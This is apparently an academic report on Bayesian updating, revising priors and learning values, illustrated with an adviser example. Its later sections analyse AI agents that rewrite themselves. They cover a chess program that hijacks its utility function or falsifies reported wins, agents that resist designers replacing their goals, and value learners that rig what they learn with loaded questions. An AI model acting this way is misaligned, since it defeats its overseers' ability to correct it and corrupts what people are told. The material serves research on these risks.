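The remaining two arguments start from the moment the evidence arrives. Gallow proposed that an agent who learns E stops caring how accurate it would be if E were false. Conditionalizing on E then maximizes expected accuracy, calculated with the agent's old credences. In a refinement the agent learns nothing, so keeping all its old credences maximizes expected accuracy, and it should keep them. In an expansion the old credences no longer cover everything that might be true, so the agent can't use them to calculate expected accuracy, and any response is permissible.

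Pettigrew finds the requirement on refinements too strict. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give a credence of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then discover that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, because you would have done so if you had known about them from the start. Your credence that Jan is a liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

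He concludes that an agent's prior has authority only as long as the agent sees the world through it. People can step back from their beliefs because of illness, grief, a sceptical argument, or the discovery that they set their credences using an incomplete list of possibilities. The discovery typically has this effect when they realise that, with the full list, they would have started from different credences and reached different conclusions. The effect is usually local. Learning about ordoliberals may unsettle your view of Jan's politics, but it won't affect your estimate of how many white rhinos are left. You may then set new priors for the affected part and conditionalize them on everything you have learned.

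One objection is that someone who moves from one credence to another without evidence would certainly have been more accurate if she had held some intermediate credence throughout. Pettigrew replies that by the time she reconsiders, she can only keep her old credence or change it, and neither choice is certain to be more accurate. The reply works, but his view has another problem. He holds that no norm governs when a prior remains binding, so an agent that tires of its prior is as free to replace it as one that has found a possibility missing from it. Someone who replaced her prior every minute would violate no diachronic norm, which is the result Carr objected to in the time-slice view.

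### Deciding in advance when to replace a prior

Pietro Ortoleva published a model in 2012 that specifies when to replace a prior. As Schipper describes it, the agent considers several priors, has a second-order belief about how probable each one is, and uses the most probable. If the prior in use gave new evidence a probability at or above a fixed threshold, the agent conditionalizes as usual. Otherwise it drops that prior, updates its second-order belief on the evidence, and adopts whichever prior is now the most probable. Evidence with a credence of 0 always falls below a positive threshold, so the model covers cases where conditionalization is undefined, provided that at least one of the other priors gave the evidence a positive probability.

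Suppose the adviser is 90 percent confident in her usual table and 10 percent confident in an alternative on which clients complain nine times in ten whatever they prefer. Both tables give candour a credence of 0.5 and treat complaints as independent given the client's preference. She returns from a holiday to find that the client has complained about all five of her latest reports. Her usual table gave this a probability of about 0.04, which is below her threshold of 0.05, so she reconsiders. The alternative gave it about 0.59, so her confidence in the alternative rises to about 63 percent. She adopts it, and her credence in candour is 0.5, because on this table complaints reveal nothing about the client's preference. If she had conditionalized with her usual table, her credence in candour would have fallen below 0.01.

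The switch is abrupt. Four complaints out of four would have had a probability of about 0.07 on her usual table. That is above the threshold, so she would have conditionalized and ended with a credence of about 0.01 in candour. One more complaint takes her to 0.5. The switch also depends on how the evidence arrives. If she had heard of the complaints one at a time and applied the test to each, none would have seemed improbable enough to make her reconsider. A bookie who knows the threshold can exploit the switch, although by Skyrms's formula the adviser would lose only about two cents per dollar at stake.

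Schipper extends the model to awareness growth. Becoming aware of a new possibility is enough to make the agent reconsider, even if it observes nothing. The agent extends each of its priors to the new possibilities by reverse Bayesianism, does the same with its second-order belief, and then adopts the most probable extended prior. Even a little doubt about the original prior can then produce a surprising change.

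Suppose the adviser is 90 percent confident in a table that gives candour a probability of 0.5 and 10 percent confident in one that gives it 2/3. She uses the more probable table, so her credence in candour is 0.5. She then realises that some clients show her reports to colleagues and others don't, which splits every row in two. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how to divide the rows, so she considers ten ways of dividing the first table and gives each 9 percent. She considers only one way of dividing the second, which keeps its 10 percent. That table is now the most probable, so her credence in candour jumps to 2/3, although every new table preserves the ratios of the one it came from.

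Schipper says one can read this as either a criticism or a generalization of reverse Bayesianism. He suggests that the generalization suits transformative experiences and ideas, which give people reason to doubt the basis of their old opinions. The example is less persuasive as a model of good reasoning. An adviser who averaged the tables by their probabilities would have a credence of about 0.52 in candour both before and after. The jump occurs because she uses only the most probable table and happened to think of more ways to divide one table than the other.

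### New hypotheses and convergence to the truth

In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a different approach, open-minded Bayesianism, which lets a learner add statistical hypotheses during an inquiry. In the "vocal" version, the learner has a catch-all hypothesis whose prior is a symbol with no definite value, and each new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all's. In the "silent" version, the learner gives no credence to the catch-all and treats all its credences as conditional on the hypotheses it has so far. When it adds a hypothesis, it gives the new one credence p and multiplies the others by 1 − p, which preserves their ratios. For example, the adviser might have credence 0.25 in candour and 0.75 in comfort after a complaint. If she then gives 0.2 to the new hypothesis that the client wants her to ask, her credences in candour and comfort become 0.2 and 0.6.

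Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether such a learner will still converge on the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. They prove that none of the versions Wenmackers and Romeijn put forward guarantees this. The learner may fail to converge if people never stop proposing false hypotheses that overfit, meaning hypotheses tailored to the data already collected.

For example, suppose the client complains at random half the time, and the adviser already has this hypothesis. Before each report, a colleague proposes a new theory that fits every past complaint perfectly and predicts that the client will complain about every report from now on. Because the theory fits so well, she gives it a credence of 0.2. Her credence in a complaint next time is then always at least 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, although the true probability is 0.5. Each theory is refuted when the client doesn't complain,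 but her colleague keeps supplying new ones. A standard Bayesian avoids this error because it sets its initial credence in every hypothesis before seeing any data.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair limits the priors that new hypotheses can receive, which gives the catch-all a definite role as a reserve. It also requires each new hypothesis to assign past data the same probability the learner did, so the hypothesis gains nothing from fitting those data. In the adviser's case, the colleague's successive theories might get priors of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and their effect on her predictions would fade. With these changes, Sterkenburg and de Heide prove a version of the lost guarantee.

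The rule also prevents old evidence from supporting a good new hypothesis that explains it. Even if the client's complaints over two years make sense only on the assumption that he wants her to ask, the adviser cannot count them as evidence that he does, and has to wait for new complaints. That seems too strict when the hypothesis is simple and she thought of it independently of the record, but a rule that allowed for such differences would need some way to tell hypotheses tailored to the record from those that were not.

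### A changed rule or a larger one

An agent that follows Ortoleva's procedure, or Sterkenburg and de Heide's, never changes its rule in the widest sense, because planned changes are part of the rule. Sterkenburg and de Heide's learner conditionalizes whenever it gets evidence about hypotheses it already has, and their procedure only adds instructions for cases that conditionalization doesn't cover. Ortoleva's agent, however, sometimes departs from conditionalization after evidence that it considered possible. His procedure therefore replaces part of conditionalization, and the betting and accuracy arguments count against it in those cases.

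Both procedures leave some decisions to the agent. The adviser still has to choose the 0.2, and if Mahtani is right, no formula determines which ratio she should keep. She has a rule for responding to evidence, but she must use her judgement when she considers new possibilities. She changes her prior in doing so, and can then conditionalize as before.

This gives her a defensible way to reach the second adviser's rule. Suppose she had assumed that only a report's frankness could provoke a complaint, and then realises that clients also complain when reports arrive late. She gives a complaint about lateness a probability of 0.375, whatever the client's tastes and independently of any complaint about frankness. The probability of at least one complaint rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for a client who prefers candour, and from 0.6 to 0.75 for one who prefers comfort. If she conditionalizes on her new table,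 her credence that the client prefers candour will be 0.4 after a complaint and 2/3 after none. The second adviser's rule gives the same values, but here they follow from her own table. A strict rule that she keep all her old credences when she refines her set of possibilities would forbid the change, because her credence in a complaint has risen from 0.4 to 0.625 without any new evidence.

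## Whether beliefs about values can be updated like other beliefs

This report has so far treated the adviser's credence of 0.5 in V, the proposition that her client prefers candour, as an ordinary belief about a matter of fact. It is also a belief about what a particular person values. The adviser has beliefs about what is valuable too, for example that frank advice is better for people even when they dislike it, and she has values of her own, such as caring whether her clients do well. The arguments for conditionalization carry over fairly well to her beliefs about what the client values, less well to her beliefs about what is valuable, and only by analogy to her own values.

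### Bets that nobody can settle

A bet on V needs an agreed way to decide who has won. The adviser and the bookie might agree to go by what the client says in an interview next year, but then they are betting on the client's answer rather than on V.

This gives the second adviser a way to avoid the sure loss. He plans to move to a credence of 0.4 in V after a complaint, although his present credence in V given a complaint is 0.25. Suppose he now expects the interview to reveal the truth. After a complaint, he could still price a bet on the interview at $25 if he also came to give credence 0.15 to "he prefers candour but will say he prefers comfort". His new rule would then affect only claims of that sort, and no bet on those ever pays out.

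It is hard to think of even an imperfect test of the claim that frank advice is better for people. One can ask how the adviser would bet if an infallible judge were going to rule on the claim, but that makes sense only if there is a fact about whether frank advice is better.

The accuracy argument depends on truth more directly. If value claims are neither true nor false, a credence in one has no truth value to be close to. On some views they are true or false, but only because of people's attitudes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call such views stance-dependent. The adviser's credence in a value claim might then become more accurate simply because she and others had come to accept the claim. The proof by Greaves and Wallace does not allow for truths that change with the believer's attitudes.

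Peter Brown's version of the argument, which compares the decisions an agent would make under each plan, holds up better because it needs neither a settled bet nor a measure of accuracy. But to apply it, the adviser must compare the stakes if candour is what matters with the stakes if comfort is. Dale and Saad mention such comparisons between moral theories as an open problem for the view that moral uncertainty should affect decisions just as factual uncertainty does. How credences should guide choices is disputed even for plain facts. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) argues that no account of how credences should guide betting makes all the premises of the Dutch book argument plausible at once.

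If value claims are never settled and are neither true nor false, only the mismatch between the second adviser's present conditional credence and his plan remains. That mismatch still looks like a fault, but someone who simply changes her mind about what is valuable has not committed it.

### What a complaint can show

There is presumably a fact about what the client prefers, even if no interview would reveal it, but it is hard to say what counts as evidence for it. In her table, the adviser assumed that clients who prefer candour complain 20 percent of the time and clients who prefer comfort 60 percent. Suppose she instead thinks that clients who prefer candour take reports to heart and complain in a passing mood, though they are later glad of the report, while clients who prefer comfort avoid confrontation. She might then swap the two figures. With the same prior and the same complaint,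 her credence in V would rise to 0.75 instead of falling to 0.25.

People often propose giving artificial agents a prior over human preferences and letting them update it. Stuart Armstrong's *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that the prior is of little use, and that working out how to update it contains "almost the entirety of the problem". The agent needs what Armstrong calls a bridging law, an assumption that links behaviour to preferences. If a man keeps ordering the same hot pot and recommends it to friends, he probably likes it. If he owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the dish, his orders show very little about whether he likes it.

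*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the formal result behind this. It describes a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how far it gives the person what they want, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

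Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. They prove this in one step, by choosing the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no preferences. For example, if a client complains about every frank report and never about a gentle one, the complaints are still compatible with the client preferring frank reports.

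| What the client wants | How this leads to behaviour |
|---|---|
| Comfort | He complains about what he doesn't want |
| Candour | His mood turns him against what he wants in the long run |
| Neither in particular | He complains about frankness from habit |

Each row predicts the same complaints. Watching the client for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows his whole policy, including what he would do in situations that never come up.

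Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then −p acting on −R gives the same behaviour as p acting on R, and the two extra minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. So we can't use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their opposite. The explanation from habit is about as short as any explanation can be. The one most people would find reasonable is probably longer, since it has to account for the strength of each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their results also depend on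 the programming language, because a contrived language could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which preferences are more likely, and that nobody can derive these from observation alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts this result. It says that any method must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from data, and it tries to learn one. But supervised learning needs training examples with known answers, so whoever decides what the people in those examples wanted has supplied the normative assumption.

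### Why more data may not correct a wrong link

Suppose the adviser is 80 percent confident in her usual figures and 20 percent confident in the swapped ones, whatever the client prefers. One complaint lowers her credence in V to 0.35. After several hundred reports, the client has complained about 60 percent of them. Two explanations remain. Either he prefers comfort and her usual figures are right, or he prefers candour and complains in passing moods. Each complaint was equally likely under both explanations, so the ratio of her credences in them is still 4 to 1. Her credence in V settles at 0.2, and no further complaint will change it. If she had been certain of her usual figures, it would have gone to 0, even if he really does prefer candour.

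Someone who infers a client's values from his behaviour may find no sign in the data that her model of his decisions is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of decision-making is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods that allow for people's mistakes still assume that behaviour follows a fixed policy. A client who is still learning what he likes would also violate that assumption.

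An agent that is certain of a wrong link may also explain away evidence that doesn't fit. For example, Armstrong points out in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that people normally say no when asked if they want heroin, but would normally say yes if someone had already given them some. An agent that assumes people know what they want has to find a preference that makes both answers correct, such as a desire for heroin only after having had it. Armstrong compares the result to the epicycles of ancient astronomy. The researcher Rohin Shah, who disagreed with him on other points, accepted that updating on the assumption that humans are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe".

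The adviser could try to correct her assumption by asking the client. If he says a week later that he was tired and is glad of the report, most people would believe this over the complaint. But his testimony is also behaviour that she has to interpret, and someone determined to defend the usual figures could attribute it to politeness. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's reports of their own values vary with the order of the questions. To trust the calm statement over the angry one, she has to assume that people are better judges of what they want when they are calm. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people share assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about each other's lapses.

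Argument can change such an assumption. A colleague might remind the adviser that she complains about her own editor's cuts and is usually grateful for them by the next day. Her principle that complaints reveal what people want now conflicts with her judgement about a particular case. The method of reflective equilibrium, associated with John Rawls, is to adjust principles and judgements to each other until they fit. Armstrong and Mindermann object that such methods have all been "underdefined and disputed", and two careful people could reach different conclusions. Still, this is how people usually revise their views about what behaviour means. If the adviser already gave the other story some credence, she might describe the colleague's reminder as evidence for it. But if she gave it none, conditionalizing could not have led her to accept it, so she has changed her prior because of an argument.

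### Learning where an intuition came from

Beliefs about what is valuable usually rest on intuitions, and people sometimes learn things that make them doubt an intuition without showing it to be false. Dale and Saad adapt an example from Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater.

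Evolutionary debunking arguments treat moral intuitions in the same way. Their premises are that natural selection shaped some or all of our values and that it does not track the truth about value. Some of these arguments cover only particular values. François Jaquet, for example, argues that the preference for our own species comes from tribal tendencies and is unjustified. Sharon Street's argument covers evaluative beliefs in general, on the assumption that there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

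Suppose the adviser finds it intuitively obvious that flattery is wrong even when it harms nobody, and this intuition raises her credence in the claim from 0.5 to 2/3. She then learns that people would have had the same intuition whether or not the claim was true, so she returns to 0.5. She no longer treats the intuition as evidence, so she seems to have changed her update rule.

A defender of conditionalization can reply that a rich enough prior would already have covered this. Suppose that from the start the adviser had credence 1/3 that her intuitions on this subject come from a process that ignores the truth. If they do, she gave the intuition probability 0.8 whether or not flattery is wrong. If they don't, she gave it probability 0.8 if flattery is wrong and 0.2 if it isn't. When she notices the intuition, her credence that flattery is wrong becomes 2/3. If she then learns that the process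 ignores the truth, her credence becomes 1/2, and if she learns the opposite, it becomes 0.8. She conditionalizes at every step, since her initial credence that flattery is wrong, given the intuition and a process that ignores the truth, was already 1/2.

This is a good answer to the pill and to debunking arguments with a narrow target, but it helps less against arguments that target all evaluative opinions. If evolution shaped all the adviser's evaluative opinions, it also shaped the 0.5 she falls back on and her view of which processes would track the truth about value. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious argument of this kind, which concludes that nobody can make even a reasonable guess at the correct values, because any principle for repairing our values would express another suspect value. They regard global arguments as arguably the least plausible, since rejecting such an argument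 may be more reasonable than overhauling most of one's beliefs.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. Dale and Saad point out that someone who doubts that moral facts are independent of our attitudes can accept an argument like Street's and keep their moral beliefs, while someone convinced of that independence may have to give those beliefs up. Facts about evolution don't settle which of them is right. Armstrong makes a parallel point about preferences. A joint prior over what people want and how they behave would let an agent update sensibly, but such a prior is essentially equivalent to the missing normative assumptions. So the reply shows that an agent that started with the right prior would never need to change its rule, but it doesn't help an agent that started with the wrong prior or had never thought of the debunking hypothesis.

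Dale and Saad recommend that powerful AI systems err towards updating too little. They reason that a correct response to a debunking argument would not make a dangerous system safe, but a mistaken one could make a safe system dangerous. They also want people to be able to correct the system's mistakes. Their argument for updating too little is based on the stakes and doesn't show that the system's original values are better supported.

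### Whether desires could be beliefs about the good

If wanting something were the same as believing it to be good, the adviser's values would be beliefs, and the rules for belief would apply to them. David Lewis argued in two papers (1988 and 1996) that a rational agent's desires cannot be beliefs about what is good.

The thesis he attacked, Desire-as-Belief, is that an agent desires A to exactly the degree that it believes A to be good:

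Des(A) = P(A is good).

He also assumed Invariance, which says that learning A does not change how much one desires A. If both hold before and after the agent learns A, its credence that A is good must stay the same too:

P(A is good given A) = P(A is good).

Conditionalizing can destroy this independence. Let A be the proposition that the client has read the frank report. The adviser has credence 0.5 in A and 0.5 that A is good, and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has credence 0.25. A well-informed colleague tells her only that either the client has read the report or it would be good if he had. She eliminates the combination in which neither is true, and the other three now have credence 1/3 each. Her credence that A is good is now 2/3, but conditional on A it is still 1/2. If she then learned A, her desire for it would have to fall, which Invariance forbids.

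According to Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Lewis assumes only that Jeffrey conditioning is a permissible way to change one's mind. Anyone who wanted to avoid his conclusion by denying that agents should conditionalize on claims about value would therefore have to say that Jeffrey conditioning is sometimes forbidden. Another way to avoid the conclusion is to measure desire by causal decision theory, which rates an option by what it would bring about and not by what it would be evidence for. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that versions of Lewis's argument still succeed there on certain assumptions, and that the one formulation that blocks them is objectionable for other reasons.

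Invariance is the weaker assumption. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) observes that Lewis worked within Jeffrey's decision theory, where the desirability of a proposition is how welcome the news of it would be. News you already have has no value. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly exciting, although hearing that you won't would be devastating. Desire for A therefore weakens as A becomes certain, and Invariance fails.

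*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* nevertheless rejects the simple thesis because of another example. Your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so you can't be much more certain that saving both would be good. By the thesis, you should want the two outcomes almost equally, yet saving both seems about twice as desirable. The thesis gives the wrong result because your credence that something is good doesn't measure how good it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had proposed instead that a rational person's desire for something should equal its expected goodness, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* defends a thesis of this kind. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial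 cases.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show how to keep both Desire-as-Belief and Invariance for purely factual propositions. They describe each possible world by a factual state and an evaluative state, and multiply the probabilities of the two, which makes facts and values independent. This is a serious drawback for an agent that hopes to learn about value from experience, because no purely factual discovery, such as where an intuition came from, can change its opinion of what is good. Bradley and List don't insist on this independence. They say that where facts and values are correlated, it is no surprise that learning A changes how one evaluates A, so there is no reason to keep Invariance.

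An agent can therefore let its desires follow its beliefs about what is good and still conditionalize, as long as it gives up Invariance and allows for degrees of goodness. After a complaint, the adviser may have less desire to send another frank report because she expects it to do less good, though she still cares about the same things. She could also stop caring whether her clients do well without changing her credence in anything.

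### When a foreseen change of preference is costly

The betting argument has a counterpart for preferences called a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with, even though it prefers to make each trade when offered. Suppose the adviser has a contract to write comforting reports next year, and would pay $10 today to exchange it for a contract to write frank ones. She knows that her tastes will change by next month and that she will then pay $10 to switch back. A trader who also knows this can sell her both exchanges. Before she has written any reports, she is back to her original contract and has $20 less.

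If she looks ahead, she can refuse the first exchange. But if she starts with the frank contract, she will pay $10 next month to get rid of it. By her present preferences, that will cost her $20, the fee plus the $10 by which she prefers the frank contract. She would therefore pay almost $20 today for an agreement that forced her to keep it. Foresight helps her no more here than it helped the second adviser against the bookie.

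Not every foreseen change in preference lets a trader exploit an agent. At three o'clock, after a late lunch, someone doesn't want to eat, but at seven she will. A trader can't buy her seven o'clock meal cheaply at three, because even at three she wants to eat at seven. Armstrong uses hunger to argue that a preference that comes and goes may be one fixed preference with a condition. The same holds for an adviser who would switch to comforting reports only after a complaint, if she already wants that to happen in that case. A trader can exploit an agent only if what it now wants for some later circumstances differs from what it will want once it is in them. Like the bookie, the trader also has to know which way the preference will change.

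Exposure to such a loss doesn't show that the later preference is worse. When the adviser foresaw a change in a credence, she could ask how much more probable the change would be if the belief were true than if it were false. She can ask this about a change in what she ultimately cares about only if there is some truth about what is worth caring about. Armstrong describes a man who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries but would love them after a few tries. Most people wouldn't mind if an AI system gently talked him into trying them, but most would mind very much if it talked him into trying heroin, although he might endorse either change afterwards. A trader could profit from either change if the man now prefers not to have the strawberries or heroin later, even if he would want them by then. To treat the two changes differently, someone has to judge which later preference is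 worth having.

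## Artificial agents whose rule can be rewritten, by themselves or by people

The adviser can change her rule only by deciding to, but an artificial agent runs on a program, so it may be able to rewrite its rule directly. The people responsible for the agent may also want to rewrite it. If the agent has a say in either change, it will judge that change by its beliefs and values at the time, just as the adviser judged the discounting rule by her present table.

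### Three ways to value a rewritten future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that can rewrite itself at every step. Each of its actions combines something it does in the world with a choice of its next policy or utility function. A policy is a function from everything that has happened so far to the next action, and a utility function scores each situation from 0 to 1. The agent aims for a high total score, but it multiplies a score t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later scores count less.

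In one example, a program plays chess through a text interface and scores well by winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | Seeks it |
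| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. Its new function gives it 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep following its present policy even if it rewrites itself. It therefore sees no difference between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, and may damage itself by accident.

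The realistic agent leaves the bug alone. It foresees that a player who is content with every result will lose games, and it judges those losses by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. If the agent has chosen well so far, it won't adopt a policy that would do worse after some observation, because it gives every observation a positive probability and so expects less utility from that policy than from the original. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. A later policy may also choose badly in situations the agent never reaches.

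The theorem assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly, knows what each rewriting would do, and cannot be rewritten by anyone else. It also assumes that the agent's scores and its predictions about the world do not depend on how it has rewritten itself. Even under these assumptions, the agent may interfere with its evidence, for example by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

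The theorem does not cover changes to the rule for forming beliefs. The agent's beliefs are a function from its history and its next action to probabilities for what it will observe. This function combines a prior with a way of responding to evidence, and the agent cannot rewrite it. But the theorem does apply if the agent considers a policy of acting as if it had different beliefs. Suppose an artificial adviser has the first adviser's table and considers acting like the second adviser. It would decline if it expected to make worse decisions, but it would have no reason to decline if both rules led to the same decisions. So the theorem, like Peter Brown's argument, supports conditionalization only through its effect on decisions.

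### Small mistakes that grow

Real agents don't optimize perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider an agent whose initial choices are within a small amount ε of the best expected total of discounted utility. Suppose each step yields at most 1 unit of utility and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10, and let ε be 0.1. A loss 20 steps later counts only about 0.12 as much as the same loss at the start, so the agent may accept a change to itself that reduces its expected total from that step onwards by about 0.8. If the change takes effect after 44 steps, the agent may lose everything it could still have achieved. In general, the worst expected loss from step t onwards is the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ), so it can grow exponentially with t until it reaches the maximum.

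Mistaken beliefs don't have this effect. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its predictions are off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most about 1.7 out of 10, however long it runs. The loss is also limited if its utility function is slightly wrong or it discounts the future too much. Such an agent does what it judges best, so it won't change itself in ways it considers worse, and it won't correct the mistake either.

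These are worst cases, in which the agent can make any change at any time and has nobody to correct it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. The loss matters only to people who care more about the later steps than the agent does, perhaps because they introduced discounting just to make the calculations manageable.

### Revising the prior behind a plan

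An agent may also want to fix its plans so that later learning can't change them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose Alice's opponent moves first and can predict exactly how she will respond. If she would swerve when he drives straight on, he will drive straight on, and she gets −1. If she would drive on regardless, he will swerve, and she gets 0. She therefore does best by fixing in advance a plan to drive on, even though swerving would be better than crashing, which gives her −10, if he did drive straight at her.

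An updateless agent applies this reasoning generally. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and carries it out whatever it later learns. The policy may require different actions after different observations, but the agent never re-evaluates the policy itself with updated credences.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (*Open-minded updatelessness*, 2023) worry that such an agent may commit itself before it has thought of everything relevant. Suppose some drivers are reckless and never swerve, and Alice gives probability p to facing one. A policy of always driving on has an expected value of −10p, because she crashes only with reckless drivers. A policy of swerving whenever her opponent drives on has an expected value of −1, so she should plan to swerve if p is above 0.1. But she has never thought of reckless drivers, so she commits to driving on. They occur to her only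 when her opponent drives straight at her, which her prior had ruled out.

A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan and might crash. An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have started with, then follows whichever available policy has the highest expected value under that prior. If Alice decides that p should have been 0.2, the policy of always driving on had an expected value of −2, so she swerves. If she decides on 0.05, its expected value was −0.5, so she drives on. Only a reckless driver would have driven on against that policy, so she is about to crash. She has revised her prior, but she still doesn't act on what she has learned about this particular opponent.

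Macé and colleagues stress that this revision is not conditionalization, and they leave open how the agent should choose its new prior. They mention reverse Bayesianism as one possibility, along with the objections to it by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson.

An open-minded agent can be exploited. If an ordinary opponent foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of reckless drivers, the opponent can drive on to make her think of them. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. But if her new prior gives reckless drivers a probability of 0.2, she would then be keeping a policy worth −2 when one worth −1 was available. Macé and colleagues show that no version of updatelessness can always avoid both problems, and they prefer the version that risks exploitation.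 Skyrms similarly concluded that Ulysses's exposure to a sure loss did not show that his present beliefs were wrong.

An open-minded agent might still want to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if revising took too much computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if other agents would treat it better when its policy was fixed and easy to predict.

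A prior can also be bad without leaving anything out. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) discusses an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), the best-known theory of this kind. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100. The agent pays because a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 under its prior. If Omega repeats the offer every week about the same toss, the agent pays every week forever.

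Suppose the agent's prior also gave a probability of 0.5 to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. The agent will then refuse to pay Omega on Earth because that policy would be rewarded in the lizard world, even though the agent has since learned that it is not there. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, but a broad prior will probably include many possibilities like this one. Demski therefore considers requiring the agent to take each piece of evidence into account eventually, which would make it stop paying Omega at some point.

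Demski imagines a critic replying that an agent with this policy would have a reason to rewrite itself to be fully updateless. Demski answers that nobody has proved that updateless agents would not rewrite themselves, and that an agent with a broad prior could notice the problem too. The critic adds that an agent must regard its own prior as the most accurate, much as someone using one of Lewis's immodest methods would recommend that method. Demski points out that this holds only when the agent compares its prior with beliefs it can write down in full. The agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate without knowing what they will be.

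Demski's best argument concerns the choice of a prior for a machine. Suppose its designers have narrowed the choice to two priors but can't tell which is correct, and a permanent compromise between the two would be disastrous. They would want the machine to find out which is correct and then act on it. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, though he doesn't have an exact condition for when to revise a prior.

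This goes beyond the original proposal. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who proposed it says they meant to revise priors only because of new possibilities or further reflection on how to set priors. An agent that conditionalizes and acts on its current credences already does what Demski wants with the two candidates. His argument therefore counts against letting an old prior determine one's actions, whereas Alice's case also requires a change that conditionalization can't make.

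### Learning what people want while acting on it

If designers discover that they gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function and try to replace it, the agent will resist, because the replacement looks worse by its current function. Everitt and colleagues note that learning may not solve this problem. If learning means exchanging one utility function for another, a realistic agent has reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It has no such reason if it is learning about something it already cares about, as the adviser does when she learns what her client prefers.

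A value learner is an artificial agent that acts on uncertain beliefs about what people value and revises them from evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies value learners that act while they are still learning. Suppose an artificial adviser will ask the client one question about his preferences and treat the answer as final. He will choose candour with probability 0.5 if the question is neutral, and with probability 0.7 if the adviser asks whether he wants it to hide bad news from him. The adviser's credence that he prefers candour (V) will end at 1 or 0, so its expected later credence is 0.5 with the neutral question and 0.7 with the loaded one.

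Suppose candour is also easier to provide, so the agent expects a reward of 10 if it settles on candour and 4 if it settles on comfort. Its expected reward is then 7 if it asks the neutral question and 8.2 if it asks the loaded one. It would sacrifice up to 1.2 in reward to ask the loaded question, although neither wording changes what the client wants.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if its expected result depends on what the learner does. In an unriggable process, the expected result is the same for every policy, so what the agent learns always has the martingale property. The artificial adviser can't meet this condition, because its expected credence is 0.7 if it asks the loaded question and 0.5 if it asks the other, and its present credence can't equal both. If it has already decided to ask the loaded question and its credence is now 0.7, it expects no change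 on average. The process is still riggable, because the agent could have asked the other question.

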